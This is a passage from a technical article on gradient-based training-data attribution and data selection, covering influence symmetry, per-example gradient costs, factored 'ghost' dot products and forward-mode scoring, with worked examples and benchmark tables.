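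The ToV paper treats the linear model as a reasonable picture of fine-tuning because the weights change little, so the network's features stay almost fixed. Its experiments give some reason for doubt. In instruction tuning with Llama 3 8B, the version with two parallel runs, which the agreement theorems cover, usually chose worse data than a variant called Interleaved ToV. This variant copies the model after each epoch, trains the copy on the validation set, and then discards it. To first order, its score is the average of the gradient-alignment scores at the checkpoints, much like TracInCP.

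Jain and colleagues suggest that the parallel runs drifted too far apart, especially in such a large model. This would fit the linear theory, in which the gap between the runs grows with every validation step. In a real network, a large enough gap would make the linear approximation fail.

### Do people get back what they contribute?

Sundararajan and Krichene used the symmetry to study recommender systems, whose users also supply the training data. They wanted to know whether users who contribute more also benefit more. They used TracIn to measure each user's outflow, the effect of that user's data on predictions for others, and inflow, the effect of other users' data on predictions for that user.

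A person's expected inflow and outflow are provably equal if the training data and later data come from the same distribution and every step uses fresh, independent examples. The proof relies on the symmetry of the dot product, so it would fail for a nearest-neighbour model, which bases each prediction on the most similar training examples. Someone with unusual data could get useful predictions from other people's examples even if their own examples were never the nearest neighbours of anyone else's.

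Real training reuses its examples, so the result was also tested on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, with a fifth held out. The correlation between inflow and outflow was 0.89 for a single split and 0.97 when averaged over ten splits. TracIn treats every pair of examples symmetrically by definition, so the experiment tests whether people's training ratings and held-out ratings behave alike, not whether the actual effects of training are symmetric.

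Even this balance depended on when training stopped. After 200 steps of training a model to predict the progress of diabetes, the smaller of the two flows was at least 76% of the larger for three-quarters of the patients. After 1,000 steps, this figure dropped to 20%, although the loss on held-out patients rose by only about 1%. Sundararajan and Krichene suggest that individual gradients can stay large even when they nearly cancel out, so the scores keep growing while the model barely changes.

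They also tried to measure both flows by removing a person's data and retraining. The film rating results were too noisy for them to report whether the flows balanced, because for 90% of people the average outflow was less than half its standard deviation across splits. In two smaller medical data sets, the balance was weaker than with TracIn (36% instead of 76% for diabetes, and 48% instead of 93% for breast cancer). Noise may account for much of that difference.

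### Retraining in both directions

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, ran a more direct test. To measure the effect of training data on test data, they removed some training data, retrained and recorded the change in test loss. To measure the reverse, they added the test data to the training set, retrained and recorded the change in loss on the same training data. Their hypothesis is that these two effects are correlated. They used about 1,000 images from each of three collections, because an individual image has a larger effect in a small training set:

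| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single images: Pearson | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Logistic regression, single images: rank | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.807 |
| Convolutional network, groups of images: Pearson | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| Convolutional network, groups of images: rank | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

The logistic regression had a single best solution and was trained without randomness, so Ko and colleagues could measure the effects of individual images. They averaged the correlations over the ten test images with the highest loss. The rank correlations are lower than the Pearson correlations, and they attribute this to the many training images with almost identical effects. A few images with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the order of all the others is unreliable.

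These results are close to what the theory predicts. The model's loss has a strict minimum, and changing one image among 1,000 barely moves it, so the influence function should be accurate in both directions. But the results do not show that the plain dot product predicts the effects of retraining. In Li and colleagues' logistic regression, one-step effects and estimated retraining effects were nearly uncorrelated, although both are symmetric to first order.

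The small four-layer convolutional network was much noisier. Ko and colleagues first tried averaging the effects of single images over several runs, but this would have taken far too many runs. To make the effects larger, they divided the training set into 30 groups, removed a whole group at a time, and gave half the training images wrong labels. The share of wrong labels rose steadily from 0% in the first group to 100% in the last, while the test images all kept their correct labels.

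This made the effects measurable, but it also made the two directions likely to agree. Removing a group full of wrong labels helps the model on clean test images, and training on clean test images makes the model fit those wrong labels less well. The number of wrong labels in each group would probably correlate strongly with both measurements. The test therefore shows that both directions can separate good groups from bad ones. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree on correctly labelled examples that differ only in relevance, which is the usual situation when people choose data for fine-tuning.

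The results for CIFAR-10 also varied with the set-up. The Pearson correlation was 0.86 in the main test, 0.69 with only 50 test images, 0.75 with 20% of the labels wrong and 0.97 with 30% wrong. Chance could explain some of this variation, since there were just 30 groups. Ko and colleagues recommend that more than 30% but no more than 50% of the labels be wrong, because too few wrong labels leave the signal weak and too many prevent the network from learning properly.

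No one has tested by retraining whether the symmetry holds between single examples in a large network. Ko and colleagues had to use groups of examples because of noise, which would be at least as serious in such a test. Testing single gradient steps instead would avoid most of the noise. One could take a step on $x$ and measure the change in the loss on $z$, then return to the same starting parameters, take a step on $z$ and measure the change in the loss on $x$. Neither Ko and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report this comparison for a language model.

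## Why a separate gradient for every example is expensive

The main practical reason to swap the roles of training and validation examples is cost. The gradient-alignment score needs a separate gradient for every example in the training pool, but ordinary training only produces the sum or average over a minibatch. Separate gradients cost extra in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy. The table gives the scale for a model with seven billion parameters and a pool of a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, with two bytes per number:

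| Cost | Grows with | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | parameters × tokens in the pool | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per checkpoint |
| Working memory | parameters × minibatch size | 224 GB for a minibatch of 16 |
| Storage | parameters × examples in the pool | 14 petabytes per checkpoint |
| Reading | size of the stored gradients | 14 petabytes for each round of queries |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

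### How the backward pass hides the separate gradients

Most of a large network's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. Take a layer with $D$ inputs and $F$ outputs. For the $b$-th example in the minibatch, let $a_b$ be the list of inputs to the layer and $e_b$ the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. The example's gradient for this layer is the $D \times F$ matrix $a_b\, e_b^\top$, which contains every product of an entry of $a_b$ and an entry of $e_b$. This is the "error times features" from the worked example, with several outputs instead of one.

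For a minibatch of $B$ examples, the backward pass needs the sum of these tables:

$$G = \sum_{b=1}^{B} a_b\, e_b^\top = A^\top E ,$$

where the rows of $A$ and $E$ are the lists $a_b$ and $e_b$. Roulet and Agarwala (2026), in *Per-example Gradients*, show that each example follows its own path through the backward pass until this last operation, which merges them. The multiplying and the adding happen together in a single matrix product, which is the kind of calculation that GPUs, the processors used for training, do fastest. The result is one table of $D \times F$ numbers, however many examples went into it.

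For instance, put $x$ and $x'$ from the worked example in one minibatch at the start of training. Their features are (1, 2) and (1, −1) and their errors are −2 and −1, so

$$A^\top E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The separate gradients, (−2, −4) and (−1, 1), never appear. The dot product of their sum with $g_z = (-1, 0)$ is 3, the correct total, but we can't tell from it that $x$ contributed 2 and $x'$ contributed 1.

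In a language model, the same layer processes every token, so the batch gradient is a sum over tokens as well as examples. The gradient for one example is the part of that sum that comes from its tokens.

For a long time, standard software did not give users the gradients of individual examples. According to *Auto-Vectorizing TensorFlow Graphs* (2019), people who wanted them in TensorFlow, then a leading framework, had to process one example at a time or perform "special surgery" on the program. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) computes them in JAX, a newer framework, using vmap, a function that turns code written for one example into code that handles a whole minibatch in parallel.

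In a network with batch normalisation, an example has no gradient of its own within a minibatch. The network rescales each example's values using averages over the minibatch, so every example's loss depends on the others. Roulet and Agarwala had to remove batch normalisation from their test models before they could use vmap.

### Computation

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about four, because each layer needs one matrix product to calculate the gradient of its weights and another to pass derivatives back to the previous layer. Calculating a gradient therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as a forward pass.

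*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) estimates that computing the gradients for a training set takes $6pD$ operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $D$ here is the number of tokens. Training on the same tokens once takes the same number of operations, so scoring a pool of examples takes about as much compute as training on it for one epoch.

Methods that use several checkpoints must compute a separate gradient for every example at each checkpoint. Ko and colleagues timed TracIn on an 18-layer image classifier. Scoring the training images against a single test image took 12 minutes with one checkpoint, 36 with three and 60 with five. With a 50-layer classifier, the times were 43, 130 and 215 minutes.

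Calculating a gradient for every example still takes far less computation than retraining. For Jain and colleagues' pool, one epoch's worth of computation per checkpoint replaces 36,865 fine-tuning runs. But large pools still require a lot of computation. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, needed about 68 hours on one H200 GPU to calculate and save compressed gradients for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples with OLMo-3-7B, even after cutting each example to at most 1,024 tokens.

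If every example had that full length, the GPU averaged about 390 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. That speed is normal for ordinary training, so the pass's unavoidable computation probably took most of the 68 hours. At the same speed, a single GPU would need about 230 days for one pass over the 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues searched with their eight-billion-parameter model.

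These estimates assume that the GPU stays busy. It often does not with the simplest way to get separate gradients, which is to run the backward pass once for each example, with a minibatch of one. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, points out that this takes about as many operations as an ordinary backward pass over the whole minibatch. Training the model requires the ordinary pass too, so doing both roughly doubles the number of operations. In practice the slowdown is much worse, because the hardware is fast only when it can work on many examples in parallel. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), which uses separate gradients for a different training method, also finds that processing examples one at a time leaves most of the GPU idle.

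Wang and colleagues measured how much computing separate gradients slows training in their work on In-Run Data Shapley. They predicted that processing a minibatch one example at a time would be slower than regular training by at least a factor of the minibatch size. In their test with GPT-2 on one A100 GPU, this naive method was more than 30 times slower than a version using factored gradients, which ran almost as fast as regular training. If the test used minibatches of 16, as their main experiments did, the slowdown was about twice the predicted minimum, so the naive method must have had other inefficiencies too. The slowdown is specific to this way of getting the gradients, and better methods avoid most of it.

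Ko and colleagues found that calculating gradients on a vision transformer took up to 10.92 times as long as running forward passes alone. This worst case is well above the factor of three expected from counting operations, and poorer use of the hardware probably explains much of the difference. In a separate test on a language model, TracIn processed about 308 queries per minute, even though it used the gradient of just one layer. Their own method, which needs only forward passes on the training examples, processed about 1,306.

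### Working memory

Ko and colleagues also found that computing gradients needed up to 5.36 times as much working memory as inference. Ordinary training needs most of this extra memory too, because the GPU has to keep the inputs to every layer until the backward pass reaches that layer. During inference, it can discard a layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it.

Separate gradients can take much more memory, because holding them all at once means storing one value per parameter for every example in the minibatch. For seven billion parameters and a minibatch of 16, that is 224 GB at two bytes per value. An H200 GPU has about 141 GB for everything, including the model.

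Calculating the gradients one at a time avoids this but leaves the GPU idle again. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* instead processes a slice of several examples in parallel. A larger slice is faster but needs proportionally more memory for the layers' inputs.

The program also doesn't need to hold every layer's gradients in memory at once. It can compute the separate gradients for one layer, use them, and discard them before moving to the next. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* calculates that the extra memory is then the minibatch size times the number of parameters in one layer, regardless of the number of layers. The largest linear layer in OLMo-3-7B has about 45 million weights, so 16 separate gradients for it take only 1.4 GB.

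Roulet and Agarwala go further and argue that separate gradients are practical in many modern models. For a text of $L$ tokens and a layer with $D$ inputs and $F$ outputs per token, the layer's inputs take up $L \times D$ numbers and the text's gradient for that layer takes up $D \times F$. If $L$ is larger than $F$, the gradient is smaller than the inputs and can temporarily use memory that training already reserves. In older networks that process a single vector per example, $L$ is 1, so the gradient is too large to fit in that memory.

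They tested this with a variant of Adam that averages the squares of the separate gradients instead of squaring their average. On a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, peak memory was almost the same as with ordinary Adam. The texts were about 2,000 tokens long and the widest layers had 8,192 outputs, so those layers did not meet the condition. Memory use was probably similar because the backward pass frees memory as it moves from the last layer to the first, which leaves room for the earlier layers' gradients.

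The time cost varied more. Across seven standard training tasks, the three that used transformers needed only modestly more time and memory. The other four needed at most twice the memory, but some ran much more slowly, possibly because compilers can save memory by calculating gradients one at a time or in small groups.

For quantities that the program can add up over the minibatch and then discard, this work removes most of the extra working memory and, for transformers, much of the time lost to poor batching. A dot product with a known validation gradient should be just as easy to handle, because the program can multiply each layer's per-example gradients by the matching part of the validation gradient, add the results to a running total for each example, and discard the gradients. But scoring a pool still requires a full pass over it, and saving the gradients for later still requires storing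 and reading them.

### Storage

If we know the validation set in advance, we don't need to store the training gradients. As soon as we have $g_x$, we can take its dot product with the average validation gradient $\bar g$ and keep only the score, which takes up 4 MB for a million examples.

Storage becomes an issue when questions about a model come at different times. Someone may want to know today why it gave a false answer and next week why it was rude, and each question needs its own validation gradient. The training gradients stay the same as long as the model doesn't change, so Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, want to calculate them once and reuse them.

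Each example's gradient is as large as the model. In 16-bit numbers, a model with seven billion parameters and the gradient of one example each take up 14 GB, so a million gradients take up 14 petabytes. The text of a 1,000-token example takes up about 4 kB, so its gradient is about 3.5 million times as large. Heo and colleagues give 16 GB per example for a model with eight billion parameters. At that rate, Jain and colleagues' modest pool of 36,864 examples would need 590 terabytes.

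The gradient for one example is reported to take 162 MB for GPT-2. A gradient for all 124 million parameters would take 248 MB, so the reported figure presumably covers only the weights of the linear layers. Leaving out some parameters is a common way to save space, and training with LoRA has a similar effect. If LoRA's added matrices had 40 million parameters in total, each gradient would take 80 MB and a million of them would take 80 terabytes.

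TracInCP needs a separate set of gradients for each checkpoint, so storing them for five checkpoints would take 70 petabytes in the original example. Stored gradients also go out of date when further fine-tuning changes the model's parameters.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, describes computing and storing a full gradient for every document as infeasible at the scale of large language models. The claim is convincing for storage but less so for computation. Li and colleagues computed gradients for 3.8 million examples with a 70-billion-parameter model in about 180 hours on two H200 GPUs, although they cut each example to 512 tokens and saved only a compressed version of each gradient.

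Even compressed gradients can take up a lot of space. Li and colleagues tested LoGRA, an earlier method, on OLMo-3-7B, with settings that shrank each layer's gradient by a factor of about 16,000. The gradients for the 2.2 million examples still took up about 1.8 terabytes. Multiplying by 16,000 gives an uncompressed size of about 29 petabytes, close to the 31 petabytes expected at 14 GB per example.

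### Reading the gradients back

Storing gradients saves time only if reading them is faster than recalculating them. A dot product takes about two operations per parameter, while calculating the gradient of a 1,000-token text takes about 6,000. The slow part of using stored gradients is moving them from disk to the GPU.

Li and colleagues measured the time spent loading stored gradients, using GPT2-small, 233,000 training texts and 1,000 queries. With LoGRA, answering the queries took 211 seconds, and 96% of that time was spent loading the gradients. They are loaded once for all the queries, so a single query would have taken almost as long as a thousand. LoRIF uses a smaller storage format to reduce the loading time.

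The stored gradients were compressed to one number for every 64 in the original. They took up about 620 GB, so the machine read roughly 3 GB per second. At that speed, loading the uncompressed gradients would take about 3.6 hours, whereas calculating and saving the compressed ones took only about 24 minutes.

Storing gradients compares even less well with recalculating them when the model is larger. Reading a million stored gradients, 14 petabytes in total, would take 54 days at 3 GB per second. Going by Li and colleagues' 68 hours for 2.2 million examples, recalculating them would take about 30 hours on one GPU. Both times could be shortened with more hardware, disks for reading and GPUs for calculation. Full gradients are therefore hardly worth keeping for a model of this size, and the choice is between compressing them and recalculating them for each round of queries.

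Recalculating gradients can also be slow. Li and colleagues compared LoGRA with EK-FAC, which approximates the influence function and calculates the training gradients again for each round. EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries on GPT2-small, while LoGRA took under four minutes. But EK-FAC predicted the effects of retraining better than any of the methods with compressed gradients in the main comparison. The gradients themselves take less time to calculate than the 20 hours suggest, since LoGRA's whole preparation, which includes a gradient pass over the same texts, took at most 37 minutes.

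### Few validation gradients, many training gradients

All four costs fall mainly on the training side, because a validation set is usually much smaller than the training pool. It may be a single output that someone wants to explain. Ko and colleagues note that when people use a small set of clean examples to find poor training data, it usually amounts to less than 1% of the training set. Even 1,000 queries would need only 1,000 separate gradients, compared with perhaps millions for the training examples.

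The average validation gradient $\bar g$ is often enough, since we can use it to rank the pool by each example's average effect on the validation set. Storing Jain and colleagues' 1,024 validation gradients separately would take about 16 TB, but storing their average takes 16 GB.

Averaging the training gradients in the same way would give a single score for the whole pool, so we couldn't tell which examples in it to keep. In the minibatch of $x$ and $x'$, we would learn that the two examples together contributed 3, but not which one helped more. Averaging within groups works only if we want to compare the groups themselves, such as whole websites or data sets.

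The training pool is usually large and the validation set small. Because the score is symmetric in the training and validation examples, we can then take a gradient step on the validation set and need only forward passes on the training pool. The difference in size disappears when we search for wrong labels by scoring every training example against itself. There are then as many validation gradients as training gradients, and averaging them would lose each example's score against itself.

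## Exact dot products without building the gradients

The score needs only the dot product of two gradients, and for a linear layer we can calculate that without building either gradient. For a layer with $D$ inputs and $F$ outputs, an example's gradient is the table $a\,e^\top$, where $a$ lists the inputs and $e$ the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The dot product of two such tables is

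$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \sum_{j=1}^{F} (a_{x,i}\, e_{x,j})(a_{z,i}\, e_{z,j}) = \Big(\sum_{i} a_{x,i}\, a_{z,i}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j} e_{x,j}\, e_{z,j}\Big) = (a_x \cdot a_z)\,(e_x \cdot e_z).$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with $a_x = (1, 2)$, $e_x = (3, -1)$, $a_z = (1, 0)$ and $e_z = (2, 4)$. The full gradients are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

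and their dot product is 6 − 4 = 2. The short way gives $a_x \cdot a_z = 1$ and $e_x \cdot e_z = 2$, whose product is also 2. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full tables take 16.8 million multiplications and the short way takes 8,193.

A gradient kept as its two lists is called a factored gradient, and one written out in full is called a materialised gradient. Both give the same dot product, apart from rounding. The dot product for the whole network is the sum of the layers' dot products.

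### Texts with many tokens

In a language model, a text's gradient is a sum of such tables, one per token. For two texts of $L$ tokens each, the dot product becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{s=1}^{L} (a_{x,t} \cdot a_{z,s})\,(e_{x,t} \cdot e_{z,s}).$$

The dot product compares every token of the training text with every token of the validation text, regardless of position. A pair of tokens contributes a lot if the layer receives similar inputs at both and the same change in its outputs would lower both losses. To compute the total, a program builds one $L \times L$ table of dot products between the layer's inputs and another of dot products between its output gradients, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results.

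Other kinds of layer have similar formulas. *dattri-LLM* treats the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, as a linear layer whose input is 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. The dot product of two inputs is then 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, so this layer affects the score only where the two texts share a token. Kim and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of their study of answer formats to exclude this effect.

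### From gradient lengths to the ghost dot-product

Goodfellow used the factoring in 2015 to find the length of each example's gradient. Putting $z = x$ into the formula for a single vector gives

$$\lVert a_x e_x^\top \rVert^2 = \lVert a_x \rVert^2\, \lVert e_x \rVert^2 .$$

For a minibatch of $m$ examples and a network of $n$ layers with $p$ units each, this adds on the order of $mnp$ operations to a backward pass that takes on the order of $mnp^2$. Goodfellow also pointed out that we can rescale each example's output gradients afterwards and repeat only the last matrix product to get a batch gradient that weights the examples differently.

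Private training needs both steps. It limits how much any one person's data can affect a model by shortening long per-example gradients and adding noise. Researchers in that field developed "ghost clipping", which finds all the lengths in one backward pass without the gradients ever appearing in memory. Meanwhile, Ren and colleagues had written the dot product between training and validation gradients in factored form for fully connected networks. Wang and colleagues adapted ghost clipping to compute such dot products for In-Run Data Shapley, and named the result the ghost dot-product. It works as follows:

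1. Add the validation example $z$ to the training minibatch and run a forward pass, keeping the inputs to every layer.
2. Add up all the losses, including the loss on $z$, and run one backward pass, keeping the output gradients at every layer. Since each example's loss depends only on its own outputs, these are the same output gradients that a separate backward pass would give.
3. At each layer, multiply the factors of each training example with those of $z$, and add the results over the layers.
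4. Multiply by the learning rate to get the scores.
5. Build the gradient for the update from the saved factors of the training examples alone, so that the model does not train on $z$.

In the previous section, the summed gradient of the minibatch of $x$ and $x'$ gave only the total of their dot products with $z$, which was 3. Adding $z$ to the minibatch lets us compute each dot product separately. The features of $x$, $x'$ and $z$ are (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1, 0), and their errors are −2, −1 and −1. Multiplying the dot product of the features by the product of the errors gives 1 × 2 = 2 for $x$ with $z$ and 1 × 1 = 1 for $x'$ with $z$. The update still uses the gradient summed over only $x$ and $x'$, which is (−3, −3).

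Many training programs average the losses instead of summing them. With three examples in the batch, this makes every output gradient a third of its proper size and every dot product a ninth. The ranking within a minibatch is unchanged, but comparisons between minibatches of different sizes are distorted.

The fifth step avoids a second backward pass, so Wang and colleagues could score GPT-2's training data at nearly the speed of regular training. Their version with the curvature term needs a second pass and took about twice as long as regular training. If the larger minibatch doesn't fit on the GPU, they suggest processing it in parts, which may also take longer.

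Adam complicates the calculation, because its denominator depends on the squares of the current gradient's entries, and these no longer split into two factors. The approximation by Ding and colleagues fixes the denominator $A$ before the step. Since the division is entry by entry, it can then move to the validation side:

$$g_z \cdot \frac{g_x}{A} = \frac{g_z}{A} \cdot g_x ,$$

and only one gradient needs rescaling, however many training examples there are. They timed their method on GPT-2 with minibatches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens. It processed 87.9 texts per second, compared with 92.4 for training without scores, and used almost exactly the same memory. Computing a separate Adam update for every example managed 25.6 texts per second and took two and a half times the memory.

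That last figure is a 3.6-fold slowdown. Wang and colleagues found their naive method more than 30 times slower than the factored one, with a model of the same size on the same type of GPU. The benefit of factoring therefore depends heavily on how well the alternative is implemented.

### When building the gradients is cheaper

The number of operations in the double sum over tokens grows with the square of the text length, so factoring doesn't always save computation. The table gives the number of operations for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and texts of 512 tokens, using the formulas in *dattri-LLM*. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation.

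| | Factored | Materialised |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to hold per text | 4.2 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations for one training text and one validation text | 2.1 billion | 17.2 billion |
| Operations for 100 training texts and 100 validation texts | 21 trillion | 1.9 trillion |

Building a gradient from its factors takes $L \times D \times F$ operations, or 8.6 billion here, and each dot product with it then takes 16.8 million. Computing a dot product directly from the factors skips the building step but takes 2.1 billion operations each time. If the training pool is large, building the gradients takes fewer operations in total with as few as five separate validation texts.

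With an average validation gradient, we can build that one and leave the training gradients factored. Write $\bar G$ for the layer's part of the average gradient $\bar g$, arranged as a $D \times F$ table. The layer's contribution to the dot product for $x$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} a_{x,t}^\top\, \bar G\, e_{x,t} .$$

This takes 8.6 billion operations per training text whether $\bar g$ averages two validation texts or a thousand. It also splits the score among the tokens of the training text. In an example from *dattri-LLM*, the model has to supply the word "Wilmington" to complete a sentence about where Michael Jordan went to high school. In a training paragraph that states this fact, the word "in" had the highest score and the first piece of "Wilmington" had the second highest.

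Wang and colleagues use the factors if two $L \times L$ tables take less memory than one $D \times F$ gradient, and otherwise build the gradients. For the 1,024-token texts on which they trained GPT-2, this means using the factors in the model's 768 × 3,072 layers and building the gradients in its 768 × 768 layers.

*dattri-LLM* instead estimates how many operations each form needs for each layer and each calculation, and picks the one that needs fewer. Its developers tested this on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, using minibatches of eight texts and one validation text, with text lengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was never more than about 2.8% slower than the better of the two fixed choices. Always building the gradients took 16% to 50% longer than the automatic choice for texts of up to 512 tokens, and always factoring took about 17% longer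 at 2,048 tokens. The largest difference was in peak memory use, which building the gradients raised 4.8-fold at 32 tokens.

### How fast exact scoring is

The main speed test of *dattri-LLM* used Qwen language models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, 512-token passages from Wikipedia and four H200 GPUs. With Grad-Dot, the library scored 613 passages per second for the smallest model and 6.9 for the largest. At the lower rate, a million passages would take about 40 hours. Averaged over Grad-Dot and two approximations of influence functions, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

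However, these runs first compressed each token's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each, so the dot products were approximate. A rival library, Bergson, also reached 110 billion parameters with Grad-Dot, at 4.9 passages per second.

A smaller test included exact dot products. It scored 1,024 passages with Pythia-410M on one A40, an older and slower GPU:

| Library | Exact, 1 validation text | Exact, 16 validation texts |
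|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 45 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Kronfluence | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Bergson | 53 seconds | 121 seconds |

With compression, *dattri-LLM* took 41 seconds for one validation text and 40 for 16. Computing exact dot products for one validation text therefore took about 10% longer. The three libraries' running times are also much closer here than in the Qwen test, probably because they all have to run the model forwards and backwards, which takes most of the time.

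Scoring at a fixed checkpoint involves no parameter update, so the backward pass can skip computing the batch gradient. This saves two of the six operations per parameter for each token. In a separate test on another GPU, exact Grad-Dot with one validation text took 16% longer without this shortcut.

### The dot product as a directional derivative

Factoring relies on the form of each layer. Another exact method works for any network that software can differentiate. Suppose we move the parameters a distance $s$ along the validation gradient and watch the loss on $x$. At the starting point, the loss changes at the rate

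$$\frac{d}{ds}\, \ell(\theta + s\, g_z,\, x)\,\Big|_{s=0} = g_z \cdot g_x .$$

The dot product $g_x \cdot g_z$ is the derivative of the loss on $x$ in the direction $g_z$. Once we have $g_z$, we can calculate this derivative without finding $g_x$ in any form.

Forward-mode differentiation computes the derivative with respect to $s$ during the forward pass. For each number the network computes, it also computes how fast that number changes with $s$. In the worked example, $\theta$ starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction $g_z = (-1, 0)$. The prediction for $x$, which has features (1, 2), is 0 and changes at a rate of −1. The loss changes at a rate equal to the error times the prediction's rate of change, $(-2) \times (-1) = 2$, which is the dot product. Each example in a minibatch has its own loss, so one pass gives a separate derivative for each example.

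The main advantage of forward mode is that it uses less memory. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) points out that ordinary backpropagation has to store values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that forward mode can release each value and its rate of change as soon as the calculations that depend on them are done. But it must also store $g_z$ alongside the weights, which takes another 14 GB for a model with seven billion parameters.

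The saving in computation is less clear. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025), which uses forward mode for statistical sampling, puts the cost at about twice that of an ordinary forward pass, in both time and memory. For a linear layer, the count comes out higher. Write $W$ for the weights and a dot for a rate of change. The layer's output $aW$ then changes at the rate

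$$\dot a\, W + a\, \dot W ,$$

because both the inputs and the weights move. That makes three matrix products instead of one, or about six operations per parameter for each token, as many as an ordinary forward and backward pass together.

Each direction also needs its own calculation. The average gradient $\bar g$ is only one direction, but scoring a pool separately against 1,024 validation examples would take 1,024 calculations. With factored gradients, one backward pass per training example is enough for any number of validation examples.

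The derivation by Ren and colleagues, which gives each training example a weight of zero, also provides a way to compute the score. The program runs the training minibatch forwards and backwards, recording how the gradient depends on the example weights. It takes a trial step with that gradient, which leaves the model unchanged because the example weights are all zero, and computes the validation loss and its gradient. It then works back through the recorded calculation to get the derivative of the validation loss with respect to each example weight.

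Standard software can do all of this without special code for each type of layer. Ren and colleagues estimate that their whole procedure, including the real update with the new weights, takes about three times as long as regular training. The ghost dot-product needs much less computation on layers that support it.

### Dropping examples during training

With either method, the scores can be ready before the model updates, so we can use them to change the update. In the Llama 3.2-1B experiment described earlier, *dattri-LLM* removed the contributions of the lower-scoring half of each minibatch from the batch gradient before the optimiser used it. When it ranked the examples separately for each layer, the same example could change the weights of some layers and not others. That version reached a perplexity of 5.11, compared with 6.31 without selection.

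Dropping examples this way saves no computation, because the model has already run forwards and backwards on them. Selection made each training step 64% longer, at 146 milliseconds instead of 89. An earlier program built only for this selection method took 154 milliseconds. Ordinary training could take more steps in the same time, though here more steps on the unsuitable data made the summaries worse.

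Scores from a single minibatch are also noisy. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) studied a related method that learns a weight for each training example and scales the weights to add up to one. An example gains weight only if its gradient aligns with the validation gradient better than the weighted average of the minibatch does. As some examples gain weight, they raise that average and make it harder for the others to keep their weight. Du and colleagues prove that if the alignments stayed constant, one example would get all the weight. In their experiments, the largest weight in a minibatch of 64 or 256 images reached between a twentieth and a quarter of the total.

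Du and colleagues trained a small network to set the weights while an image classifier learned from real and synthetic pictures. Increasing the minibatch size from 64 to 1,024 raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 73.8%, compared with 68.3% without selection. More validation data also helped. On three of their data sets, accuracy averaged 61.5% with five validation images per class and 65.4% with the full validation sets.

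The Llama experiment used far less data per step, with eight training examples and one validation example from a pool of 16. Its method is simpler because it only ranks examples and learns no weights, but the individual rankings were probably still unreliable.

### The costs that factoring leaves

Factoring removes the need to hold full per-example gradients, but it still requires a backward pass on every training example. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) raises this objection to computing scores during training, since scoring the whole pool then requires training on all of it. That defeats the purpose if the aim is to find a small subset and train only on that. The model also changes during the run, so scores computed early and late are not strictly comparable.

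Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, avoid most of the backward passes by approximating the scores. They calculate gradients only for a small set of "landmark" examples and estimate the other examples' scores from their similarity to the landmarks. They measure similarity with directional derivatives, which describe each example with little computation. In fine-tuning experiments, this made data selection up to 3.5 times as fast, and in most cases the chosen data was at least as good as that from the best existing methods.

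The ghost dot-product also needs the validation data before training starts. That works when the target is a public test or a fixed sample of the task, but not when the goal is to explain an answer from the finished model. For that case, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and scoring the data with them afterwards, which again requires a separate pass over the pool for each checkpoint.

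*Traceprop* (2026) avoids an extra pass over the training set by saving a compressed version of each example's gradient factors during training, so the validation examples can be chosen later. According to the paper, the usual preparation takes one or two extra passes, which often take more compute than the fine-tuning itself. But the saved gradients come from different points in training, when the parameters were different, whereas the score uses training and validation gradients computed at the same parameters.

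Storing the factors without compression would help little. For a 512-token text, they take up a quarter as much space as the full gradient of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, and for a 1,000-token text about half. At 2,048 tokens they take up as much space as the gradient. If all the layers were like this one, the factors in the earlier example would still take up about 7 petabytes, compared with 14 for the gradients.

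## Compressing and storing the gradients

Compressing the gradients avoids both storing them in full and recomputing them for each new validation example. A program makes one pass over the training pool and stores a compressed version of each gradient. To score the pool against a new validation example, it computes only that example's gradient, compresses it in the same way, and takes its dot product with each stored gradient.

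### Random projection

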